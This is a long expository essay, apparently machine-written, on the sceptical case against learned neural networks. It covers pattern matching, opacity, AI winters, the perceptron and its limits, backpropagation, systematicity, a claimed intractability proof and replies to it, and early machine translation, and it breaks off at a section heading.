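# Pattern matching, general intelligence and AI winters: the sceptical argument and the replies to it

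## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to get computers to do things for which people need intelligence. For decades most researchers wrote knowledge into programs by hand, as rules. Until the 1980s most AI textbooks did not mention learning, according to *What is deep learning?*, in the textbook Deep Learning with Python. Today's systems get their abilities mostly from examples. Engineers set up a neural network, a very large formula arranged in layers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it (the parameters) until its outputs are right. These networks recognise faces and translate, and those called large language models hold conversations and write software.

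A sceptical argument has accompanied trained networks since the 1950s. Assembled from its various versions, it has three premises:

1. Models trained on examples match patterns and do not understand.
2. They are black boxes. Anyone can see what goes in and what comes out, but nobody can read the workings from the parameters, so the models resist tuning when they go wrong.
3. Overpromising about AI has ended before in "AI winters", collapses of money and interest.

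From these the sceptic concludes that the present approach will not reach general intelligence and that its funding will collapse.

The two halves of that conclusion need different support. Whether learning from examples runs into a ceiling depends on the machines, while a collapse of funding depends on what investors and governments expected and how long they were willing to wait. A technique with no ceiling in sight can still disappoint people who wanted results in two years, and one that has reached its limits can remain useful. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists three ways for an AI boom to end. In the one he calls realism, users learn what the technology cannot do and expectations fall slowly, without a crash. Opacity is relevant to both halves because faults that nobody can repair would limit the systems and put off paying customers.

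"General intelligence" is the hardest term in the argument to define. Here it means the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. The definition matters because a forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will never come can be right under one definition and already wrong under another. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, contrasts his claim with recent research papers that deny it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, take the common definition of AGI, an AI that can do everything a human can do, and ask whether humans themselves are general.

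### How a network learns from examples

Critics have usually had supervised learning in mind, which means adjusting a model's parameters so that its outputs match the correct answers for a set of examples. To train a network to read handwritten digits, for instance, people collect images and label each one with the digit it shows. The training program runs an image through the network, compares the output with the label and computes the size of the error. It then uses an algorithm called back-propagation to work out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the error. It moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error and goes on to the next image.

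To show the arithmetic, suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, which starts at 1 and multiplies the input. The example is the input 2 with the answer 6. The output is 2, and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* slightly reduces the error. The update subtracts the slope times a small step size, here 0.05, which gives *w* = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the error is 5.76. Further updates bring *w* close to 3.

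Nothing in this loop refers to understanding. Training keeps whatever parameter values make the error small, and very different internal procedures can make it equally small.

### Four things that "pattern matching" can mean

Give a learner *x* and *x*² for the whole numbers from 0 to 10, then ask it about 20.

A program that stores the eleven pairs and copies the nearest one answers 100. This is retrieval, the most literal kind of pattern matching. IBM's Watson computer, which beat human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, worked somewhat like this. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that Watson located phrases in its database that were statistically similar to the question.

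A better program draws straight lines between neighbouring points. For 2.5 it gives 6.5, where the true value is 6.25. This is interpolation, and it goes beyond retrieval because the program has no stored case for 2.5. Within the range of its examples, the program is never off by more than a quarter. At 20 there is no neighbour on the far side, and if the program extends its last line, the one from 81 to 100, it gives 290.

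Now suppose the examples come on cards, and the serial number in the corner of each card happens to equal the answer. A program that reads only the serial number scores eleven out of eleven, but if the card for 20 has the serial number 7, it answers 7. The serial number is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no reliable connection with it elsewhere. A 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang suggests that reading-comprehension systems of the time relied on similar shortcuts. When they added to each passage an irrelevant sentence that resembled an answer, average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

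To answer 400, a program needs something equivalent to "multiply the number by itself", where the number can be any number. The fourth sense is the lack of such rules, and it is the one that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) cares about most in *Deep Learning*. His standard example of a rule is the equation *f* = *ma*, which works for any mass and acceleration, whether or not anyone has tried those values before. In 1997 he trained small networks on a very simple rule, which was to return the number they received. The numbers were in binary, with one input and one output for each digit, and all the training numbers were even. The networks handled even numbers they had not seen before, but for 15 (1111) they gave 14 (1110). Every training number ended in 0, so the connections from the last input had nothing to learn from, and training had pushed the last output towards 0.

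In the squares example, a question that repeats a training example does not distinguish the four systems. The retriever, the interpolator, the card reader and the program with the rule all give 49 for an input of 7. The data also fit answers other than 400 for an input of 20. The formula *x*² + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)…(*x* − 10) agrees with *x*² on all eleven examples but gives about 6.7 trillion at 20. A learner that answers 400 is therefore relying on a preference for simple rules as well as on the data, and so is the person who marks that answer correct.

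A system can also be a pattern matcher in one sense and not in another. The program that reads serial numbers has a general rule that works on any card, but the rule is about the wrong thing. So evidence that a model uses a shortcut does not show that it cannot represent rules, and a model that has the rule for one task may rely on retrieval in the next.

### Siegel's case from labels and Marcus's ten concerns

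Eric Siegel's *AI is a Big Fat Lie* (2019), published on the site KDnuggets, based its version of the argument on the need for labelled data. Siegel is a machine-learning consultant who once taught Columbia University's graduate course on AI. He argued that a machine can improve only if its answers can be checked against labelled examples to see whether a change has helped. Watson's builders had 25,000 past *Jeopardy!* questions with their answers, which let them turn each question into a series of yes-or-no predictions (is this candidate the answer?). Translation has large amounts of text in two languages. But Siegel wrote that there was no labelled data for "talking like a person", and so no route to it. He also argued that progress on narrow tasks would not provide a route, because intelligence is not a single scale. In his view, a network that goes from spotting 90% of the trucks in a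 set of photographs to spotting 95% has moved no closer to common sense.

Marcus's paper ranges wider. Its ten concerns about deep learning, which means training networks with many layers, come to this:

1. It needs enormous numbers of examples. A person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 can use the word at once.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers badly. A system trained on the Atari game *Breakout* failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.
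3. It has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a clause.
4. It struggles with inferences that go beyond what a text states.
5. It is not transparent.
6. It makes little use of prior knowledge. Networks that predicted how towers of blocks fall had to approximate Newton's laws from pixels.
7. It does not separate causes from correlations.
8. It presumes a stable world, which suits the game of Go better than politics or economics.
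9. Its answers are good approximations that nobody can fully trust. One classifier took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle.
10. It is hard to engineer with, because success in one setting carries no guarantee for the next.

Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", and Marcus was describing the techniques of 2018. He wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several and combine it with programs that manipulate symbols by rule. But he thought many of the ten problems shared a cause, the failure to generalise beyond the space of the training examples. His networks trained on even numbers had shown the same failure.

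The black-box premise corresponds to the fifth and tenth items. "Tuning" here means changing one behaviour of a trained model, not choosing the settings of a training run, which engineers do every day. In an ordinary program, an engineer can find the line responsible for a behaviour and edit it. In a network, Marcus wrote, developers can identify a parameter only by its position, not by a label describing what it does, and any one behaviour may depend on many parameters that also affect other behaviours. He was less sure than some of his readers about how much this matters. He allowed that the opacity might not matter if a system is robust enough, though in medical diagnosis or financial trading people may want to know why it made a decision.

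### What language models changed

Developers train a current language model in stages, and only part of the process is supervised learning in Siegel's sense.

The longest stage is self-supervised pretraining, in which the correct answers come from the text itself, so nobody has to write them. A program splits a huge body of text into tokens (words and pieces of words), hides what comes next, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is about 4.6 if that probability was 1% and about 0.7 if it was 50%. The rest of the training loop works as before.

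The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. These data are often requests paired with good replies, some written by people, and the old description of supervised learning fits this training exactly. In reinforcement learning, the model has no reply to copy. It produces a whole answer, which gets a score from a program that checks the result of a sum or runs the code, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The update then makes the steps of high-scoring answers more probable. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, get much of their ability from reinforcement learning.

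This most weakens Siegel's argument from labels, because ordinary text turned out to be, more or less, the labelled data for talking like a person. In Agiledrop's podcast episode *Are we headed towards an AI winter?* (2024), he acknowledged that language models were humanlike in a way he had never expected to see in his lifetime. He kept his conclusion, however, arguing that pretraining rewards a model for the next word, while being right is a different and higher goal, towards which reinforcement learning had so far moved the models only to some degree. More recently he has called AGI infeasible outright, in Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. His original argument survives only as the narrower question of whether anyone can score success. A checker can mark a proof or a computer program, but it is much harder to say what could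 score good judgement in running a company, Siegel's own example of what AGI would have to do.

Marcus anticipated training without human labels. He discusses systems that learn from video by predicting the next frame, and judges that they would still need large amounts of data, lack explicit variables and be no easier to interpret or debug. His judgement has held up on data and on opacity, since Senator finds the weights of today's models difficult if not impossible for humans to examine. Other parts of the argument are now harder to apply. A user can type the definition of "schmister" into a chatbot and ask which relatives qualify, and the model will apply the definition without any change to its parameters. The claim that models fail outside their training examples is also harder to test, because it is difficult to say what lies outside examples that include much of the public internet.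 And a model trained by reward can reach solutions that no example contained, so "copying" no longer describes the training, though it may still describe the result.

### Four measures of a winter

An AI winter is a sustained fall in funding for AI and interest in it after disappointed expectations. Researchers adopted the phrase in 1984 by analogy with nuclear winter. Marcus warned of one in 2018 because he thought driverless cars and chatbots might fall short of their publicity, and he later made firmer forecasts. "Funding and interest" covers several things that need not rise or fall together, so it helps to track research money, the number of researchers, revenue from selling AI, and technical results separately.

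In the 1970s, AI researchers found that many of their central problems belonged to classes for which every known method takes explosively longer as the problem grows. This is about as clear a technical ceiling as the field has met. Funding also became harder to get at a few leading American laboratories. Yet membership of the main professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, according to Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM. Joining a society takes little commitment, and the figures don't show how many members had paid research posts, but people do not seem to have been leaving the field. Marcus gives this same decade as his example of a winter that "devastated the field".

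AI methods advanced in the 1990s even though money was short. After the market for expert systems (programs built from specialists' hand-written rules) collapsed, start-ups lost their backers and grants became scarce. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. In those same years, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, statistical methods took over language processing, and in 1996 a neural network that read handwritten digits went into commercial cheque-reading machines. Hand-written rules did have limits, but the shortage of money also affected people working on methods that were still at an early stage.

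## The perceptron and later claims that networks cannot learn enough

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in a 1957 report at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, was one of the earliest machines to learn from labelled examples. It was also the subject of the first famous proof that such machines have limits. Critics have continued to propose limits for networks with more layers and more data. A proof of this kind holds only for the machines and data it describes, so much of the argument is about whether the description fits the networks people build.

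### How the perceptron learned

A perceptron unit takes in a list of numbers, which might be the brightness of points in an image. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b* (the bias), and compares the total with zero:

ŷ = 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b* > 0, and ŷ = 0 otherwise.

To train the unit, Rosenblatt showed it an example whose correct answer *y* he knew, and changed the weights by the rule

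*w* ← *w* + η(*y* − ŷ)*x*

where η is a step size. If the answer is right, *y* − ŷ is zero and nothing changes. If the unit gives 0 and should have given 1, the rule adds a multiple of the input to the weights, so the same input produces a larger total next time. In the opposite case it subtracts. The bias follows the same rule, as the weight on an extra input that is always 1.

For example, a unit can learn "or", which means answering 1 if either of two inputs is 1. The weights and *b* start at zero, η is 1, and the unit goes through the cases (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) in order, repeatedly. It makes its first mistake at (0,1), where the total is 0 and the answer should be 1, so *w*₂ and *b* both rise to 1. After three more corrections over the next two rounds, the unit has *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1 and *b* = 0, and it gets all four cases right.

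If some set of weights classifies every example correctly with room to spare, the perceptron's learning rule finds a set that classifies them all correctly after a finite number of corrections. Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that this number is at most (*R*/γ)², where *R* is the length of the longest input and γ is the room to spare, measured as the distance from the dividing line to the nearest example.

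The publicity went much further. In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the work, presented the perceptron to reporters. The *New York Times* wrote that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. It said later versions would recognise people and translate speech. The reporters saw a simulation on an IBM computer that learned, after fifty attempts, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. A purpose-built machine, the Mark I, had a grid of 400 light sensors and learned to distinguish simple shapes and letters.

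Networks can now recognise people and translate speech, but this took about half a century, far longer than newspaper readers in 1958 had reason to expect.

### What one layer cannot compute

Exclusive-or is a small change from "or": the answer is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. No single unit can compute it, whatever its weights. To get all four cases right, the weights would have to satisfy four inequalities:

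- (0,0) must give 0, so *b* ≤ 0
- (1,0) must give 1, so *w*₁ + *b* > 0
- (0,1) must give 1, so *w*₂ + *b* > 0
- (1,1) must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0

Adding the conditions for (1,0) and (0,1) gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, or *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > −*b*. Since *b* is zero or negative, −*b* is at least zero, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is positive, which contradicts the condition for (1,1). If someone applies Rosenblatt's rule to these four examples, the weights never stop changing.

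Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proved much more than this in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The machine they analysed has a layer of detectors between the image and the final unit. Each detector can compute any function of the points it is connected to, such as whether three particular points are all black. The detectors are fixed, and only the final unit learns. Minsky and Papert asked how many points the detectors need to be connected to. They found that to compute parity (whether the number of black points is odd), at least one detector must be connected to all the points in the image.

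The proof supposes that no detector takes input from more than *k* of the *n* points. Any function of *k* inputs that are 0 or 1 equals a polynomial of degree at most *k*, so the final unit's total is also a polynomial of degree at most *k*. Shuffling the points does not change parity, so the total stays on the correct side of zero under every shuffle, and so does its average over all shuffles. (If a total is exactly zero, a slightly lower bias makes it negative without changing any answer.) The average is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in *m*, the number of black points. As *m* goes from 0 to *n*, the correct answer alternates between "even" and "odd", so this polynomial must change sign *n* times. Its degree is therefore at least *n*, so *k* must equal *n*. The same proof covers exclusive-or, which is parity for two points.

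A detector that receives the whole image as input could compute parity by itself, leaving nothing for the learning unit to do. So the theorem is a serious limit only on machines that have both small, fixed detectors and a single layer that learns.

### Adding a layer

Exclusive-or means "at least one, but not both". One unit can compute "at least one" and another can compute "both", and a third can combine them:

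- OR unit: 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5 > 0
- AND unit: 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5 > 0
- Output unit: 1 if OR − AND − 0.5 > 0

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | OR | AND | Output total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Copies of this small network can also compute parity without any unit that receives more than two values. With eight inputs, four copies compare the inputs in pairs, two more compare the four results, and a last one compares those two results to give the answer.

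Researchers in the 1960s knew that extra layers helped, but they lacked a good way to train them. Rosenblatt's rule requires the correct answer for the unit it is adjusting, and the examples supply one only for the output. They don't specify, for instance, that the OR unit should compute "or". The sharp threshold is a further obstacle, because a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, which leaves no slope to follow.

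David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams dealt with both problems in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). Others had worked out the underlying method earlier, among them Paul Werbos in his thesis of 1974, but the 1986 paper made it widely known. It replaces the threshold by a smooth curve, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 and has the slope σ(1 − σ). The chain rule of calculus then gives each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) its share of the error. Let *h*ⱼ be the output of hidden unit *j* and *v*ⱼ the weight from it to the output unit. With the error ½(ŷ − *y*)², the computation runs backwards through the network:

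1. For the output unit, δ = (ŷ − *y*) × ŷ(1 − ŷ).
2. For each hidden unit, δⱼ = δ × *v*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ(1 − *h*ⱼ).
3. Each weight falls by η times the δ of the unit it leads into, times the value that comes in along it.

If the output is 0.6 and should be 1, then δ = −0.4 × 0.24 = −0.096. A hidden unit with *h*ⱼ = 0.5 and *v*ⱼ = 2 has δⱼ = −0.096 × 2 × 0.25 = −0.048. The minus sign means the update raises the weights into this unit from every positive input, because a larger *h*ⱼ would move the output towards 1. If *v*ⱼ were −2, the update would lower those weights. One backward pass is enough to calculate the updates for every weight in the network, and it takes not much more computation than running the network forwards.

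In a longer chapter from the same year, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained networks on exclusive-or and parity. Their method lacked Rosenblatt's guarantee, because following the slope of the error can end at weights that are not the best available, but they reported that this rarely happened in their tests.

That settled the mathematical point, but not every claim that people have drawn from the book. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) distinguishes two readings of it. The narrow reading, which is proved, is that single-layer perceptrons cannot represent certain functions. The broad reading is that even perceptrons with several layers cannot handle more complex functions at any practical size. Minsky and Papert had invited others to confirm or reject their "intuitive judgment" that the extension to many layers would be sterile, and it turned out to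 be wrong.

### How far the book cut off the money

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and, in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), examined the common story that *Perceptrons* stopped research on neural networks for fifteen years. He found that the proofs could be interpreted in more than one way. Some people who worked on networks took them as a reason to find a training method for several layers. The interpretation that prevailed was that the whole approach had to be abandoned, and Olazaran attributes much of its success to the rise of symbolic AI, which builds programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. By the late 1960s symbolic AI had its own laboratories and a privileged position with the American defence agencies that paid for most of the work.

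The timing supports him. The group at the Stanford Research Institute, which had built perceptron-like machines, turned in the mid-1960s to a mobile robot that planned its actions symbolically. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University moved towards adaptive signal filters after failing to find a good rule for training several layers. Both groups changed direction before Minsky and Papert's book came out in 1969, but the two had been presenting their results for some years by then, so their arguments may have had an influence before the book did. Other researchers, including Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen, developed networks throughout the 1970s.

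The book probably did more to discourage new funding for networks in the 1970s than to cause the initial cuts. Reviewers could cite it as a respectable reason to reject a proposal. But funding agencies in 1970 could also see for themselves that networks had done little of what the Navy had promised and that nobody knew how to train bigger ones. Symbolic AI soon faced cuts of its own, for different reasons.

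### Systematic thought

By 1988 backpropagation had revived research on neural networks. That year, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn objected to them on other grounds in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They were less interested in whether networks could compute a given function than in why people who have one mental ability also have related ones. For example, any English speaker who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity.

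A symbolic system explains this easily because it builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rule, so a machine that can build one can build the other. In a network, the two thoughts could be unrelated patterns of activity, and someone could train the network to have one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be wired to manipulate structured symbols, but they argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware. Defenders of networks therefore had to show systematic behaviour in a network that did not merely implement a symbolic system.

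For a long time the experiments supported Fodor and Pylyshyn. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice", and on the command "jump" by itself. The networks almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni changed the training and got a very different result. They first tested 25 people on an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles ("dax" for a red one, for example) and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times or reversing the order of two parts. The participants saw 14 worked examples and then had to produce the row of circles for 10 new instructions. About 80% of their answers were exactly right.

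The network was a standard transformer, the type used in current language models, with no special parts for symbols. Lake and Baroni trained it on many small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. Each task's input contained some worked examples and a new instruction. "Dax" might be red in one task and an operation in the next, so memorising word meanings didn't help. Training could only reduce the error by making the network better at working out meanings from the examples and combining them. When Lake and Baroni froze the weights and gave the network the same test as the people, it did about as well. It also made similar mistakes, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they had included human-like mistakes in the training answers.

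The skill did not extend far beyond the kinds of problem the network had practised. On existing tests, the same training almost eliminated errors in combining familiar words in new ways, but it did not help with outputs longer than those in training or with new sentence structures.

The experiment answers the claim that ordinary networks cannot behave systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still object that they wanted a theory in which systematicity had to appear, whereas the same architecture would have produced an unsystematic network if it had been trained on a different series of tasks. A psychologist who wants to know why all human beings think systematically has reason to insist on such a theory, although people also get years of practice in combining words. An engineer who wants a system that behaves systematically can do without one by choosing suitable training.

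### An argument from Python

In 2022 the information scientist Csaba Veres used the success of networks as an argument against them in a forum post, *My argument against AGI*. He wrote it for a competition in which the philanthropic Future Fund invited challenges to its views on AI.

According to Veres, supporters of deep learning argue that because networks translate well without using grammatical rules, human language must not depend on such rules either. Geoffrey Hinton had said in his Turing Award lecture that machine translation was the last nail in the coffin of symbolic AI. Veres pointed out that networks also write correct programs in Python, so by the same reasoning Python would not be a symbolic system, even though people designed it with an explicit grammar. A network's success at a task therefore does not show what the task involves when people do it. Without this inference from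 networks to people, Veres thought, there was no scientific reason to expect deep learning to get further towards general intelligence than symbolic AI had. He added that networks can imitate a symbolic system when there are plenty of examples of its output, as with language and Python, but struggle with planning, where there are not.

The point about Python is a good one, and it also applies to Lake and Baroni. A network that matches people on a test need not work as people do. Evidence about how a network works has to come from inside it, and researchers have since found some. But Veres's conclusion doesn't follow, because he removed only one reason for optimism about deep learning, and an engineer can have others. One commenter observed that the fund cared about what AI systems could do, whether or not they resembled the human mind. Another asked why the argument did not apply to brains,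 which are also networks of neurons. Veres replied that brains clearly do manipulate symbols, though nobody knows how, and he agreed that artificial networks can represent symbolic computations too. He denied that current networks learn to do it, which is a claim about training that the Python example neither supports nor undermines.

Veres wrote that he had not found a language model that could reliably identify what "it" refers to in "The dog chased the cat but it got away" and "The dog chased the cat but it tripped and fell". A reader gave each sentence five times to GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, and judged all ten answers correct. GPT-3 did worse on a logic question. It repeatedly answered that "the moon is made of green cheese, and cows chew cud" does not imply that the moon is made of green cheese, apparently because that conclusion is false. When invented words replaced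 the moon and the cows, it sometimes got the same inference right.

Veres also said in the discussion that writing complex code requires symbolic reasoning, while writing simple programs does not. Language models have since written long and complex programs. Either these models have learned something that deserves to be called symbolic reasoning, or writing complex code does not require it.

### A claimed proof of intractability

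Veres offered reasons for doubt, whereas van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and so that some program behaves as people do. But they claim that nobody can find such a program by learning from examples in any feasible amount of time.

A problem is "feasible", or tractable, in the technical sense used here if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, *n*. If the number of steps grows as *n*², doubling the input quadruples the work. If it grows as 2ⁿ, each additional digit doubles the work, and no computer can handle inputs of a few hundred digits.

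Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has unlimited access to perfect data. She can draw samples from a distribution *D*, and each sample pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of those that are human-like in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit *K*, for which

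Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the score of a random guess. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. Ingenia needs to beat that only by the margin ε(*n*), which can be small as long as it does not shrink faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. She may use any training method, present or future, and it does not have to work on every attempt. These terms are very generous, and the paper argues that a task intractable under them must be at least as hard in the real world.

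The proof links Ingenia's task to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The samples are strings labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

Now suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, let it produce a program, and test the program on fresh samples. After several attempts, they would look at the best program. If it beat the coin, the labels would be predictable, and if it did not, they would not be. The fast learner would thus solve a problem that has no fast solution, so there can be no such learner. (Hirahara's result, like nearly all results of this type, rests on the unproved but widely held belief that certain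 hard problems have no fast algorithms.)

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like under casual testing but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They think the same holds for individual abilities such as language or reasoning. They also argue that modelling the mind piece by piece would not help, because a quick way to make the pieces and combine them would itself be a quick solution to the whole problem.

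### Whether the proof is about people

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the argument proves far too much. Its mathematics does not refer to human beings, so "human behaviour" can be replaced with "the labels of the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection used to test image recognition. The same steps then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although networks have done so since 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

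He traces the problem to a change in the meaning of *D*. The paper introduces Ingenia's task with *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets *D* be any distribution that a program can sample from in a reasonable time. A method that learns human behaviour quickly might fail completely on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the proof reaches no contradiction. The proof is valid if Ingenia's method has to work for every such distribution, as the paper's appendix requires. But it then shows only that no method can learn every function that a fast program can compute. Computer scientists have known something like that since the 1980s, and it does not establish whether human behaviour is among the functions that are hard to learn.

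A supporter of the theorem can point out that *D* is not completely arbitrary, since its data must be quick to generate. Guerzhoy answers that this excludes too little. It still allows "behaviours" that are meaningless strings no person would produce, or the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that can't feasibly be reversed. Human data are highly structured. A record of chess games, for instance, has to follow the rules of chess. Similarly, satisfying a list of logical conditions is intractable in general but easy when each condition involves only two variables, so nobody can call a particular list hard without looking at it.

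One might try to repair the proof by finding something unlearnable in human behaviour. People with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, perhaps including ones as hard to learn as a hash function. Guerzhoy doubts that this works. If the training data include the intermediate steps on the paper, the learner's task may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a cipher, nobody can predict the result, but we learn little about intelligence from that. Algorithms complex enough to cause the difficulty also probably already exist as computer code, from which a model could learn them.

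Any repaired proof would also have to account for the learner's preferences, such as the preference for simple rules that leads a learner given the squares of 0 to 10 to answer 400 for 20. A preference that suits the data can make an otherwise hopeless search manageable. Networks for image recognition succeeded partly because their design suited the structure of photographs. Nobody knows whether a design exists that suits human behaviour as a whole. Guerzhoy says he has not proved that learning such behaviour is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that artificial general intelligence is inevitable.

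The theorem sets a low bar for success, which was meant to make the result stronger, but it also means that a modest success would count against applying the theorem to human data. Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than a random guess from their vocabulary. This does not refute the theorem, which is about how the computation required grows as situations get longer, not how much is required at any fixed length. But it makes it hard to believe that human behaviour is as unpredictable to a learner as the labels in Perfect-vs-Chance.

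### Later versions

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. His paper on the types of scepticism, from the same year, adds an argument about evolution. If producing something with human-level language were intractable, then either evolution, a physical process, did it by an exponentially unlikely accident, or the belief about hard problems is false. Guerzhoy thinks anyone forced to choose should doubt the belief. This argument is less decisive than his point about the data, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour and had to succeed only once, at one level of complexity, while an intractability result concerns what happens as complexity grows without limit.

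The same paper sorts sceptical arguments by the type of limit they assert. It finds that many are claims about what a network can learn from a feasible amount of data, even when they sound like claims about what a network could ever represent. Experiments can test such claims, and some have already failed. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text could not learn meaning. They noted that GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, could not complete "Three plus five equals", and predicted that no model trained only on text would be able to. Within months, its successor GPT-3 could. This does not settle their philosophical claim that such a model would not understand what it wrote.

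Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the more sweeping claim that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They argue that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that people act in non-ergodic environments, which roughly means that even a very long record of the past may not represent what will happen next. They reject two replies. The first relies on both theorems showing that a large enough network can approximate any function in a very wide class and the principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. The second cites rising scores on standard tests, which Landgrebe and Smith attribute partly to test questions leaking into the training data and to developers training for the tests.

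The approximation theorems show only that suitable weights exist, as the weights for exclusive-or did in 1969, not that any training method will find them. But an unpredictable environment is unpredictable for people too, and they act intelligently in it without an accurate model of everything around them. So Landgrebe and Smith need a further reason why a brain can cope there and a computer cannot. The principle about simulating physical processes therefore matters a great deal to their case. If it is true, a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, and the remaining question would again be whether anyone can find the right program.

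## Machine translation, the Lighthill report and the disputed winter of the 1970s

The first large cuts in AI funding fell mostly on programs that followed hand-written rules, starting with programs for translating Russian. The arguments about what networks can learn had little to do with these cuts.

### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian entered Russian sentences spelled in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University had planned the demonstration with IBM. Newspapers across the United States put it on their front pages. One headline was "Robot brain translates Russian into King's English".

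The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting stems and endings separately. Hutchins explains in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* how the rules worked. Some dictionary entries carried code numbers. The entry for *mayor*, for example, had the code 110, which made the program look back for a word with the code 21. In the phrase *gyeneral mayor* it found one, so it reversed the two words and printed "major general". Other rules chose between meanings. The stem *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal", and the program picked "angle" for *ugla* and "coal" for *uglya*.

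Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin had chosen the sentences themselves. Historians usually give the number as 49, which is how many Garvin listed in 1967, though IBM claimed more than sixty in its press release and the press reported only twelve. Many of the sentences were close variants, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal" and "Ammonite is prepared out of saltpeter".

Dostert acknowledged that the demonstration was small and compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight. But he forecast that in five years, perhaps three, machines might well be translating in important fields of several languages. He also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about 17 times its rules. This estimate leaves out how quickly ambiguities multiply. If every word in a ten-word sentence has two possible meanings, the sentence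 has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of meanings, and the program needs a way to reject all but one.

### What ALPAC compared

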